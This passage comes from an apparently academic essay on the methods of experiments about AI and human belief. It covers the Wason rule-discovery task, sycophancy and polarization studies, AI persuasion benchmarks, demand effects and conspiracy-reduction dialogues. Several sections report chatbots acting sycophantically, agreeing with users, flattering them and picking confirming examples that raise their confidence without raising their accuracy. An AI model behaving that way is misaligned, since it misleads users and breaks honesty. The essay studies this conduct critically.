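But effects can shrink for reasons unrelated to the laboratory. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) studied nudges, such as reminder letters, which change how a choice is presented but not the options or incentives. They compared trials in academic journals with all the trials run by two large "nudge units" that work with governments in the United States. The nudges in the journals had far larger effects on average, although those in the nudge units' trials still had a clear benefit. Both sets consisted largely of field trials, so artificial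 settings cannot be the main reason for the gap.

DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the gap between published trials and the nudge units' trials to publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish trials with significant results. Suppose a reminder really raises enrolment by 2 percentage points, but a small trial can reach statistical significance only if it finds a rise of at least 6. Only trials that overestimate the effect by chance will reach significance, and someone who reads only those will think reminders work at least three times as well as they do. The nudge units' records avoided this bias because they included the failures. Survey experiments on political persuasion also tend to find larger effects than field studies do, and anyone comparing the two has to separate the effect of the setting from the effect of publication bias.

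### Where the dispute ended

Many of the original effects have held up. People still make the conjunction error in the Linda problem, and natural frequencies still help people interpret mammogram results. But in the studies described here, the share of people making the error with Linda ranges from none of the 20 students who estimated counts to about 90% of those who ranked probabilities. The conjunction fallacy has no single true rate, because the rate depends on the wording, the format and the person described. A single experiment on AI and belief gives one point in a range like that, and its confidence interval accounts for chance in who took part but not for the researchers' choice of task.

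The two sides never agreed on what counts as an error. The mammogram problem has a right answer that matters to a patient, but someone who calls Linda a feminist bank teller may only be giving the most informative description. Cheng and colleagues' live chats about real quarrels are more like the Linda problem, because it is less clear what would count as an error in them.

The experiments also did not establish how often people make these errors in ordinary life. Kahneman and Tversky thought people typically judge one possibility at a time, while Gigerenzer thought they typically learn from counts. Both claims are plausible, but to check them, someone would have to interrupt people at random moments, as in Brunswik's study, and record what they were judging and what information they had.

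## Do the tasks and AI systems tested resemble those people use?

Some tasks in research on AI come straight from older research on bias. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule. He asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three, and answered yes or no to each. According to Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, people typically guessed something like "increasing by 2" and proposed sets that fitted the guess, such as 6, 8, 10. They kept hearing yes and often became quite confident. But the rule was only that the numbers increase, so a yes to 2, 4, 7 would have shown them that the guess was wrong.

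### A guessing game with a chatbot

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) turned Wason's task into an experiment on sycophancy by having a chatbot choose the examples. They recruited 557 people on Prolific, who all started with the sequence 2-4-6. Participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then gave them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. The median participant finished in 5.4 minutes.

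The researchers randomly assigned participants to versions of the chatbot that chose sequences in different ways. The table shows four of them.

| Version | How it chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | To fit the rule but contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
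| Confirming | To fit both the rule and the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth version had instructions to praise the participant's thinking but none about sequences, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. Users of the default chatbot did no better than users of the one instructed to confirm, and they became more confident although hardly any of them were right.

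The effects on confidence are large and clear. The evidence on discovery is weaker for the planned comparison between the default and disconfirming versions, where the 95% confidence interval just reaches zero. The gap between the default and random versions is much larger, but it came from an exploratory analysis. People also dropped out unevenly. In the random group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. The random group would still be well ahead even if none of those who left had found the rule.

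Batista and Griffiths explain the result without assuming any bias in the user. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that the rule is "even numbers rising by 2" and a 30% chance that it is "any even numbers". The chatbot offers 8-10-12. If the rule were "any even numbers" and the chatbot picked at random, a sequence rising by 2 might come up one time in ten. By Bayes' theorem, the user's new confidence in the narrower rule should be:

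(0.7 × 1) / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.70 / 0.73 ≈ 96%

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the chatbot chose the example without regard to the user's guess. In the paper's notation, the user thinks the data come from p(d | true process), but they come from p(d | h\*), where h\* is the user's own hypothesis. A chatbot that picks examples only to match the guess would have offered 8-10-12 under either rule, so the example is not evidence for either one and the user should still be 70% confident.

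The paper also proves that sycophancy of this kind leaves the average confidence of a whole population of such users unchanged. If 70% of them state the narrower rule and 30% the broader one, and each gets examples that fit the rule they stated, some become surer of the narrower rule and others drop it, but their average confidence in it stays at exactly 70%. If the examples were drawn from the true rule, "any even numbers", that average would fall to about 10% after a single round. The group therefore gets no closer to the truth, although most of its members become more certain.

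The experiment had no group that worked without AI. Random sequences are much more informative than the ones people tend to choose for themselves, as Wason's participants had shown. The default chatbot therefore did worse than an unusually helpful source of examples, but it is unclear whether people would have done better without AI.

### When it makes sense to look for confirmation

Researchers criticised Wason's task long before anyone used it to test chatbots. Klayman and Ha argued that trying cases you expect to fit your guess, which they called a positive test strategy, is often a sensible way to find out that the guess is wrong. Whether it works depends on how the guess relates to the truth.

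One of their examples is a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell its products. If any visual advertising would work, running more commercials will never reveal the mistake, because they will all succeed. Wason deliberately designed his task this way, so that the guess is narrower than the true rule. But if humour is what sells the products, a serious commercial will fail and the manufacturer will learn something. If only prime-time commercials work, the manufacturer can find that out only by running commercials, and trying magazines would teach it nothing.

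Positive tests are especially useful when the thing in question is rare. Imagine that 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and that a doctor's theory about who is at risk picks out 10 people, 5 of whom have it. If she examines people she thinks are at risk, half of them will turn out to be healthy and show her that the theory is flawed. If she examines people she thinks are safe, only 5 in 990 will turn out to be ill. In general, when a hypothesis picks out about as many cases as really exist, and p is the share of cases that have the property:

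(chance that a positive test fails) / (chance that a negative test fails) = (1 − p) / p

If only 1% of cases have the property in question, a positive test is 99 times as likely as a negative one to expose an error in the hypothesis. Klayman and Ha thought most real questions are about small minorities like this, such as stars with planets or people who develop schizophrenia. If so, Wason's task made positive testing look like a bad habit when it is usually a good one.

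Klayman and Ha mention the rule that Batista and Griffiths later used. If the rule is "three even numbers", someone who guesses "increasing by 2" can propose 1, 3, 5 and be told that it doesn't fit. But in the chatbot version, participants could not propose sequences and saw only ones that fitted the rule, so they could never get that answer.

A positive test is useful only if it can fail. Someone who suspects that cheese gives them headaches can eat cheese and keep a diary, and days without a headache will count against the idea. If they instead ask a chatbot why cheese might cause headaches, it can supply reasons whether or not cheese is to blame. The objection is therefore weaker against Batista and Griffiths' result, because people in their study got their evidence from a chatbot instead of from the world. It is stronger when people go on to try out what they were told, as they do with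 a recipe or a piece of code.

A real chatbot might also mention that the headaches could come from skipping coffee. In the number game, it contributed only the next sequence, so it could not help in this way. To find out how often chatbots bring up something the user has overlooked, and whether this outweighs their tendency to agree, researchers need tasks in which chatbots have something to add.

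### Thirty tasks and a group without AI

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran such an experiment with 1,510 US adults. To avoid picking tasks that would favour one result, they took all 30 from an earlier study by Benjamin Enke and colleagues, who had collected most of them from experts in behavioural and experimental economics. The tasks included dividing $1,000 between a savings account and shares, estimating a tax bill, deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger, and rating a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Many of the tasks paid real money.

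Each participant did ten tasks. After reading a task, they clicked a button to show which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". On some tasks they then decided immediately, and on others they first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot. This was either a baseline chatbot or a more sycophantic one that was also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, chosen at random.

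The baseline chatbot was already sycophantic. It favoured the participant's leaning in 62% of the considerations it raised, and the more sycophantic version did so in 77%.

Conlon and Schwardmann wanted to know whether such conversations push people further in the direction they were already leaning. They define polarization as the average choice of people who were leaning up minus the average choice of people who were leaning down. Suppose that without AI the two groups choose 60 and 40 on a scale of 100, and that with AI they choose 57 and 43:

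- Polarization without AI: 60 − 40 = 20
- Polarization with AI: 57 − 43 = 14
- Effect of AI: 14 − 20 = −6

To compare tasks with different scales, the researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation of choices in the group without AI. If that standard deviation is 25 points, an effect of −6 points becomes −6 / 25 = −0.24 SD. A negative number means the AI brought the groups closer together, which the paper calls depolarization. The measure would not detect an AI that moved everybody by the same amount in the same direction. If the averages moved from 60 and 40 to 70 and 50, polarization would still be 20 points.

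In the actual experiment, the baseline chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.11 SD and raised those of people leaning down by 0.10 SD, for a total effect of −0.22 SD. Without AI, the gap between the two groups was just over 1 SD, so the conversations closed about a fifth of it. The table compares each chatbot with having no conversation, in SD units.

| Outcome | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
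|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap between the two groups' confidence that "up" was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors, in tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty about one's choice, in tasks without one | +0.13 | +0.20 |

People made smaller errors after talking to the baseline chatbot, which is the best evidence that it informed them rather than merely nudging them towards the middle. One participant was leaning towards taking on a lot of tedious counting jobs for pay and asked about doing 20. The chatbot was flattering and agreed that this would earn more, but it also warned that such work can drag. The participant settled on 10.

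Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed nearly all of the depolarization, so flattery did affect participants. The second row of the table is more worrying than the first because the more sycophantic chatbot made each side surer that it was right, even though it did not drive their choices apart. Its advantage in accuracy over no AI was also less certain, and fell within the margin of error once the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and people. More certainty without a reliable gain in accuracy is close to what this literature means by unwarranted confidence, and a study that recorded only choices would have missed it.

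Three minutes of extra thought might have had the same effect as three minutes with a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann reply that depolarization was no greater in tasks where people deliberated for longer, and that it depended on what the chatbot said. Both points count against this explanation, but a comparison group that spent the time rereading the task or making notes would have tested it more directly.

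### The result that experts did not expect

Before reporting these findings, Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked them to predict the outcome. Most (84.7%) correctly expected the baseline chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82.3% predicted that, if it was, it would increase polarization. Only 10% predicted a fall in polarization at least as large as the actual one, which was 0.13 SD in this comparison because Conlon and Schwardmann handled three yes-or-no tasks differently. Only six of the 249 correctly expected that the chatbot would reduce polarization even though its sycophancy increased it.

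The experts surveyed read short descriptions of all 30 tasks and still expected sycophancy to cause harm, which helps to answer the complaint that the tasks were too dull for it to matter. They were right that chatbots flatter people but drew a false conclusion about the effects, which is a reason for caution in relying on expert opinion where there is no experiment.

The results for individual tasks show how much a study's conclusion can depend on the task chosen. The estimated effect was negative in 25 of the 30 tasks and at least marginally significant in 10. It was positive and marginally significant in only one, where participants said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 tasks, one such result could easily be a fluke, but a team that had studied only this task might have reported that AI polarizes consumers.

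### Compared with what?

In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to a flattering AI felt more in the right than people who talked to a critical one. This is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's result, because the two studies made different comparisons. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the more sycophantic chatbot produced 0.18 SD more polarization than the baseline one, so a paper that left out the group without AI could accurately report that sycophancy increases polarization. But compared with that group, neither chatbot made people more polarized.

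*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots with and without special instructions in experiments on politics. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. It was instructed to validate one group's views on gun control and to challenge another's, and it had no special instructions for a third group. A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

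*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that in Rathje and colleagues' study, the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while the challenging one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The GPT model without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity. If the study had compared only the validating and challenging versions, the difference in extremity would have been about 5 points, nearly twice the effect of validation on its own, and readers might have assumed that this figure described ordinary chatbots.

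The choice of comparison also affects whether people seem to want flattery. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants chose between a fairly agreeable chatbot and a very agreeable one, and found the very agreeable one slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Today's chatbots may already be as agreeable as people want.

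Default chatbots look harmful in the number game, harmless in the political conversations and helpful in the economic tasks. Some of this disagreement comes from the comparison conditions, but the chatbot could also contribute much more in some tasks than in others. In the number game it could only choose examples, while a tax calculation gives it many opportunities to correct the user.

The three studies' findings are much more consistent on what makes sycophancy harmful. In the number game, the selection of examples was enough to mislead even a perfectly rational user. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments best predicted the effect on choices, followed by agreement and then flattery. In a third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, Rathje and colleagues separated validation from facts. When the chatbots supplied facts, validating ones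 made attitudes more extreme than challenging ones did, but without facts there was no such difference. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. The conclusion that one-sided evidence does more damage than compliments has held up in three quite different settings, which is a better reason to expect it elsewhere than any single effect size.

### From thirty tasks to everyday questions

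Conlon and Schwardmann checked several ways in which ordinary use might be worse than their experiment, including whether their baseline chatbot was less sycophantic than most. They sent the standard opening messages for all 30 tasks to 54 other models from eight companies and analysed the first replies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but about 65% were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the experiment's more sycophantic version. There was no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

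People might also turn to AI for the decisions in which it does most harm. Before each choice, participants said whether they would rather use a conversation on this task or save it for a later one, and for a random 1% of participants, the answer decided which happened. The baseline chatbot depolarized choices by 0.20 SD whether or not people had wanted to talk about the task. They wanted its help more with complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less with moral ones.

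Finally, heavy users might be more easily swayed. The depolarizing effect was considerably larger among people who used AI at least once a week (0.26 SD) than among the rest (0.10 SD). Frequent users have most of the conversations, so weighting the results to reflect that would increase the average depolarizing effect.

These checks deal well with differences between models and between people, but less well with differences between tasks. The researchers fixed the list of tasks in advance, which prevented them from choosing tasks to suit their conclusion. But the tasks are still not representative of chatbot use, because they reflect what economists like to study. For example, one is a number-guessing contest, which hardly anyone asks ChatGPT about.

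The chatbot could also help in these tasks by explaining unfamiliar rules and doing calculations, an advantage it often lacks elsewhere. The depolarizing effect was nearly twice as large when participants had got a comprehension question wrong, although this difference could be due to chance. In a quarrel with a partner, by contrast, the user knows far more than the chatbot, which gets only the user's side of the story and has little information to correct it with.

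Participants clicked a button to show their leaning only a minute or two after first seeing each problem, so the leaning was probably weak and easy to revise. Someone who asks a chatbot about abortion, or about a business they have spent two years planning, starts from a much firmer position and has more to lose by giving it up. The researchers also wrote participants an opening message that stated their leaning, and about 86% sent it unedited. Many real questions don't reveal what the user hopes to hear, which would give a chatbot less to agree with, though others reveal it with much more feeling.

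The conversations were also short. The chatbot's instructions asked for about two sentences at a time, and everything took place in a single session of about an hour. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identity or self-image is involved, such as in politics and personal conflict. Their experiment is strong evidence against the claim that sycophantic AI generally makes people's decisions more extreme, but much weaker evidence about those two areas.

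### When the model is replaced

All these results also depend on the particular models tested, which companies replace every few months. Conlon and Schwardmann randomly assigned people to use either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2. With the baseline instructions, the two models had similar effects. When both were given the same instruction to be more sycophantic, GPT-4o still brought people closer together, by 0.09 SD, but GPT-5.2 did not.

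Models differ in how much they flatter people by default. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found GPT-4o notably more sycophantic than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This suggests some caution about older experiments on GPT-4o, though less about those in which researchers instructed the model to be sycophantic. The report also found more sycophancy in replies about hobbies and social relationships than about medicine or mental health, so a model's average score may not reflect how sycophantic it is in the conversations a researcher is studying.

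One finding about political persuasion changed within about a year, when newer models were tested. In 2025 a team including Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le reported that Claude 3.5 was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements. The three then tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that AI was more persuasive than the advertisements (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). A conversation with AI raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for lower, in-state college fees by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement.

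The data are not enough to conclude that each generation of AI persuades better than the last. Chen and colleagues ran one study in August 2025 and another in November, and only Grok 4 was in both. Its effect on opinions about immigration was 18.8 points in the first study and 12.0 in the second, and its effect on opinions about the minimum wage was 12.7 and then 10.7. In the first study the chatbots argued one side to everyone, while in the second they argued against whatever each participant believed. A change of design can therefore move the estimate by as much as one might expect from a change of model, and comparing an old study with a new one mixes the two effects.

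Only some findings carried over to the newer models. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least in both studies. Earlier work by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had found that AI is more persuasive when instructed to rely on information, but in the November study this depended on the model. The same kind of instruction raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points and cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0.

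The earlier result depended on both what a model writes when given a certain instruction and how people react to it. Researchers who keep their transcripts can recheck what models write without recruiting anyone. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which newer models came out before data collection had finished. The researchers gave those models the same prompts, compared the new explanations with the ones participants had read, and judged that the results would probably have been much the same with the newer models.

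Conlon and Schwardmann's survey of 54 models is a larger check of the same type. It is cheap enough to repeat with every release, and it would show if chatbots began to give mostly one-sided arguments. But someone would have to run the experiment again to find out whether a new feature, such as a memory of earlier conversations, had changed how people respond to the same words.

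## Are participants changing their minds or giving the expected answer?

Someone who rates a belief lower after talking to a chatbot may have changed their mind, or may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see and gone along with it. Psychologists call the second kind of change a demand effect. It is produced by a study's demand characteristics, which are cues about what the researchers expect. We would learn little about ordinary use from a demand effect, because people at home have no researcher to please.

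### The good subject

The idea came out of research on hypnosis. In the early 1960s, Martin Orne tried and failed to find a task so pointless that only a hypnotised person would keep doing it. He gave people about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and told them to continue until he returned. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Others kept working for hours even when a card told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next.

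In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) also describes asking some acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour. They typically asked "Why?", while others who got the same request after agreeing to take part in a brief experiment asked "Where?" These trials were informal and had only a few people in each group, but they persuaded Orne that participants want a study to succeed. He thought they try to be a "good subject" by working out the hypothesis and confirming it, mostly without realising it.

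For this to distort a result, three things have to happen, according to Corneille and Lush in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*. Participants first have to form an idea of the hypothesis, and they may get it wrong. They then have to want to comply, although some people prefer to defy the researchers. Finally, they have to be able to produce the response. Anyone can move a slider on a rating scale, but it would be much harder to fake a correct answer to a difficult question.

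Corneille and Lush stress that faking is only one way to comply. People can also imagine an experience vividly enough to have it, or bring it about without noticing. They cite a 1966 experiment in which participants tasted distilled water and had to say whether it contained salt. About 30% later said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt. A participant who expects a chatbot to change their mind could similarly feel that it has. Their answer would be sincere, but their expectation would have produced some of the effect that the researchers attribute to the chatbot's arguments.

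Asking people afterwards whether they guessed the hypothesis doesn't reliably show whether they did. Orne described a "pact of ignorance": participants suspect that knowing too much would spoil their data, and researchers don't want to throw the data away, so neither side asks many questions. In a 2008 study by Nichols and Maner, which Corneille and Lush describe, participants heard the hypothesis at the start, but none admitted knowing it at the end.

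### Asking the same question twice

In many experiments on AI and belief, participants rate a belief, an AI argues against it, and they rate it again. Orne had already written that when a test comes both before and after a treatment, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected". An AI that argues for only one side also shows participants which way they are expected to change.

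Asking the same question twice may also discourage people from changing their answers, because they like to seem consistent. Someone who remembers answering 85 may hesitate to answer 60 ten minutes later. In 2021 Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded that asking twice distorts results so little that researchers should do it whenever they can. A later paper, *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, cautions that this advice rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers.

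A comparison group that also answers twice only partly solves the problem. If its members chat about pets between the two ratings, they have no reason to think that anyone wants their belief to change. The two groups then differ in what they think is expected of them as well as in what they have read, and either could explain the difference in their ratings.

Some of the studies of harm described earlier are more exposed to this problem than others. Wu and colleagues asked for ratings before and after an AI reply, so their participants could easily have guessed that the researchers were interested in the change. Cheng and colleagues' participants each talked to only one chatbot, so a flattered participant who wanted to help would have had to guess that the flattery was supposed to make them feel more in the right. Conlon and Schwardmann's main result is even harder to explain this way. Most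 experts had predicted the opposite, so participants are unlikely to have made their choices more alike to please the researchers.

### How large are demand effects in general?

The usual test is to tell some participants what the researchers expect and see whether their answers change. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies of this kind. On average, telling participants the hypothesis moved their answers towards it by 0.21 standard deviations (measured as g, which includes a small correction for sample size).

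The effects varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 0.28 between studies and 0.18 within them, for a total of √(0.28² + 0.18²) ≈ 0.33. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new case would probably fall, runs from −0.46 to 0.89. If the effects follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of them are negative, meaning that people moved away from what the researchers said they expected. Demand can therefore hide a real effect as well as create a false one. Orne had predicted something similar, because he suspected that very obvious cues make people overcorrect in an effort to be honest.

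Large online studies have mostly found no sign that participants change their answers to match what researchers expect. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five published political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, participants read an article about a white supremacist group's plan to hold a rally, which either did or did not emphasise the group's right to free speech. Telling some participants what the experiment was meant to show did not change the results on average, and even paying participants to answer as the researchers expected changed the results only in some cases.

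Mummolo and Peterson suggest that participants in online surveys may be unable to give the expected answer even if they want to. They usually see one version of the material and never meet the researcher, so they have to guess what the other versions are like. They may also not care. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, raises the less comforting possibility that many people never took in the hypothesis because they were hardly reading.

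The more recent *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 2,254 people on Prolific. One experiment asked participants to share money, one asked them to judge a moral dilemma, and one was designed to change their attitudes towards a group. Participants' behaviour, judgements and attitudes did not detectably change when they were told the hypothesis. Being told did change what they thought the study was about, so they had evidently read it, and inattention doesn't explain the null results.

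Studies like these measure the effect of telling participants the aim. If participants have already guessed it, telling them adds little, and the researchers will find no difference even if everyone is giving the answer they think is expected. This is a minor problem for a vignette whose purpose is hard to guess, but a larger one for an experiment in which an AI spends several minutes arguing against a belief the participant has just stated.

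### Asking openly for high or low answers

Economists have developed a method that does not depend on participants being naive. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) tell some participants that they expect higher answers than normal and tell others that they expect lower ones. If these statements influence people more than any hidden pressure in the study does, the average answer people would give without pressure lies between the two groups' averages.

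The same reasoning gives limits for a treatment effect:

- Lowest plausible effect = treated group asked for low answers − control group asked for high answers
- Highest plausible effect = treated group asked for high answers − control group asked for low answers

Suppose a chatbot makes people more certain of an opinion. Its users average 72 out of 100 when the researchers ask for high answers and 68 when they ask for low ones, while people who did not use it average 61 and 59 respectively. The lowest plausible effect is 68 − 61 = 7 points and the highest is 72 − 59 = 13. Participants giving the expected answer might then account for part of the measured effect, but not all of it.

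De Quidt and colleagues tried the method on 11 standard economic tasks with about 19,000 people. In the weak version, the researchers told participants that they were expected to do more, or less, of something than they normally would. The resulting bounds were only 0.13 SD apart on average. In the strong version, the researchers told participants that doing so would be a favour to them, and the bounds widened to an average of 0.6 SD, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 depending on the task. People can therefore comply when asked, but in an experiment on whether pay makes people work harder, even the strong requests did not widen the bounds enough to include zero.

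De Quidt and colleagues think the weak version already signals the expected answer more strongly than a typical study does. That seems right for their tasks, in which people mostly divide money, take risks or do tedious work. It is less certain when participants rate the same belief before and after an AI argues against it, because that procedure may be a clearer signal than one sentence in the instructions. For those experiments, 0.13 SD may be too low an estimate.

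### The conspiracy dialogues

The best-known experiments of this type are about a benefit of AI. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and explain why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in one sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The 2,190 people in the analysis had all named a conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or higher.

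Some of them then had three rounds of conversation with the AI, which had instructions to persuade them that the theory was false. It had their reasons for believing the theory and could answer them directly. Others talked to it about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average, and everyone then rated the same statement again.

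In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the persuasion group than in the comparison group, and the drop was still there two months later. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. These results surprised many researchers, because earlier attempts to talk people out of conspiracy theories had achieved little. But they were also the results a participant would expect the researchers to want.

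People don't seem to have simply lowered their ratings after any conversation about their theory. In the 1.2% of cases where the theory was unambiguously true, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme of experiments on people, belief did not fall significantly, a difference of about 21 points from the other cases. But there were few such people, and the AI may have conceded that they were right. If it did, they had no reason to think the researchers wanted them to change their minds.

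### Changing one part at a time

In *Just the Facts*, the same team (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) ran two new experiments, with 2,193 people in all, to find out which parts of the procedure mattered. The first used GPT-4 and had eight conditions. One closely repeated the original conversation, and each of the others changed one feature of it. The second used GPT-5.2 and brought back the unrelated chat. The table gives the average fall in belief on the 100-point scale.

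| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (baseline conversation) | 10.9 |
| 1 | Told participants that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| 1 | Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Instructed the AI to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | Instructed the AI to be brief | 13.8 |
| 1 | Instructed the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
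| 1 | Took the first rating before participants explained their evidence | 10.3 |
| 1 | Left participants' own evidence out of the statement they rated | 13.3 |
| 2 | Nothing (baseline conversation) | 14.6 |
| 2 | Replaced the conversation with one tailored message | 11.8 |
| 2 | Had participants chat about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

The unrelated chat controls for regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. The study admitted only people who rated their confidence in a theory at 50 or more. Someone whose confidence varies from day to day around 48 would be admitted on a day when they felt 55 sure and left out on a day when they felt 40 sure. Some people therefore enter on a high day, and their next rating will tend to be lower even if nobody argues with them. People in the unrelated chat had met the same threshold and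 fell by only 1.4 points, so regression to the mean can account for little of the 14.6-point fall. The result also shows that answering twice, or spending a few minutes with an AI, isn't enough to move people much.

Two other conditions address problems with the ratings. Explaining the evidence for a belief may have changed participants' first rating, but belief fell by about as much when the rating came before the explanation. Participants may also have conceded only that their particular evidence was bad. But belief still fell by 13.3 points when the rated statement left that evidence out, so they had become less sure of the theory itself.

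In one condition, the researchers told people that the AI would try to persuade them. Belief fell by 9.1 points, so the effect doesn't depend on participants thinking that the AI has no agenda. This condition sounds the most like a test of demand effects, but participants who knew the AI's aim didn't necessarily know the researchers' hypothesis. They might have supposed that the researchers hoped the AI would succeed, or that the study was about how people resist persuasion. Participants eager to help would lower their ratings in the first case and keep them high in the second. The instructions also described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental", which may have softened the disclosure.

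The experiment was also too small to detect moderate differences. For the conditions that did not differ clearly from the baseline, the true difference had to be about 6 to 7 points, or 53% to 63% of the baseline effect, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If telling people about the AI's aim reduced the effect by a quarter, the experiment would probably not have detected the reduction. The 95% interval for this condition includes a loss of slightly more than half the effect, although Costello and colleagues estimated a 97% probability that at least half remained.

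The conversation without facts is better evidence about whether participants gave the expected answer. They read the same introduction as in the baseline condition and rated their belief twice, and the AI still told them that the theory was false. It then relied on stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims of the September 11 attacks. Participants therefore had a hint about the expected answer, yet their belief fell by only 3.8 points. If they had mainly been trying to please the researchers, they should have done so here as well.

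This makes 3.8 points a rough upper limit on how much demand contributed, and the true figure is probably lower. Some people may have found the stories convincing, and judging by the unrelated chat in the second experiment, about 1.4 points of the fall might have happened without any argument. But the estimate is imprecise, because the conversation without facts produced about 35% of the baseline effect, with a 95% interval from 1% to 72%. Facts may also make it easier to comply. A person who wants to be helpful may feel foolish giving way to a sad story but comfortable giving way to an argument about the melting point of steel. The experiment could not detect this kind of compliance.

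After the second rating, people whose belief had fallen explained what they had found persuasive. They overwhelmingly mentioned facts and logic that addressed their own claims. This fits the researchers' account, but someone who had lowered their rating to be helpful would presumably also have given a sensible-sounding reason.

### How much could demand explain?

In the second experiment of 2026, the baseline conversation reduced belief by 0.88 SD compared with the unrelated chat. That is about four times the average demand effect in the meta-analysis (0.21), but almost the same as the upper end of the prediction interval (0.89). If the conspiracy dialogues were among the studies most affected by demand, demand effects could in principle account for the entire result.

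Subtracting 0.21 from 0.88 gives 0.67 SD, or about 10 points, but this is only a rough guide to the size of the real effect, partly because SD units depend on who is in the sample. Costello and colleagues divided the effect by the spread of the first ratings, which was only about 15 points because they had excluded everyone whose rating was below 50. In the first experiment, the spread among people in the baseline condition grew from 15.6 points before the conversation to 24.6 afterwards. The same 10.9-point fall in their ratings is therefore 0.70 SD if divided by the first spread but 0.54 SD if divided by the average of the two.

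The two figures also measure different things. The 0.21 comes from studies in which researchers added an explicit cue, often to tasks quite unlike this one, while the demand in a conspiracy dialogue comes from the procedure itself. The effects of demand and persuasion don't necessarily add together, because someone fully convinced by the arguments has no need to pretend, and someone who resents being pushed may report less change than they feel.

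The comparison within the experiment is more informative than the subtraction. For demand effects to explain nearly all of the 0.88 SD, participants would have to comply readily with an AI that uses facts and hardly at all with one that doesn't. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the facts changed their minds. Demand effects probably contributed a few points to the fall in belief, and most of the rest was probably a real change of mind.

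Few effects are this large, and demand could more easily explain smaller ones. The rise in certainty that Conlon and Schwardmann found, for example, was no larger than the average demand effect. Demand may not have caused that rise, since few participants would have guessed that the researchers were interested in it. But the large effect in the conspiracy dialogues isn't evidence against demand in other studies merely because they also use a chatbot and a rating scale.

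### A warning that reduced persuasion

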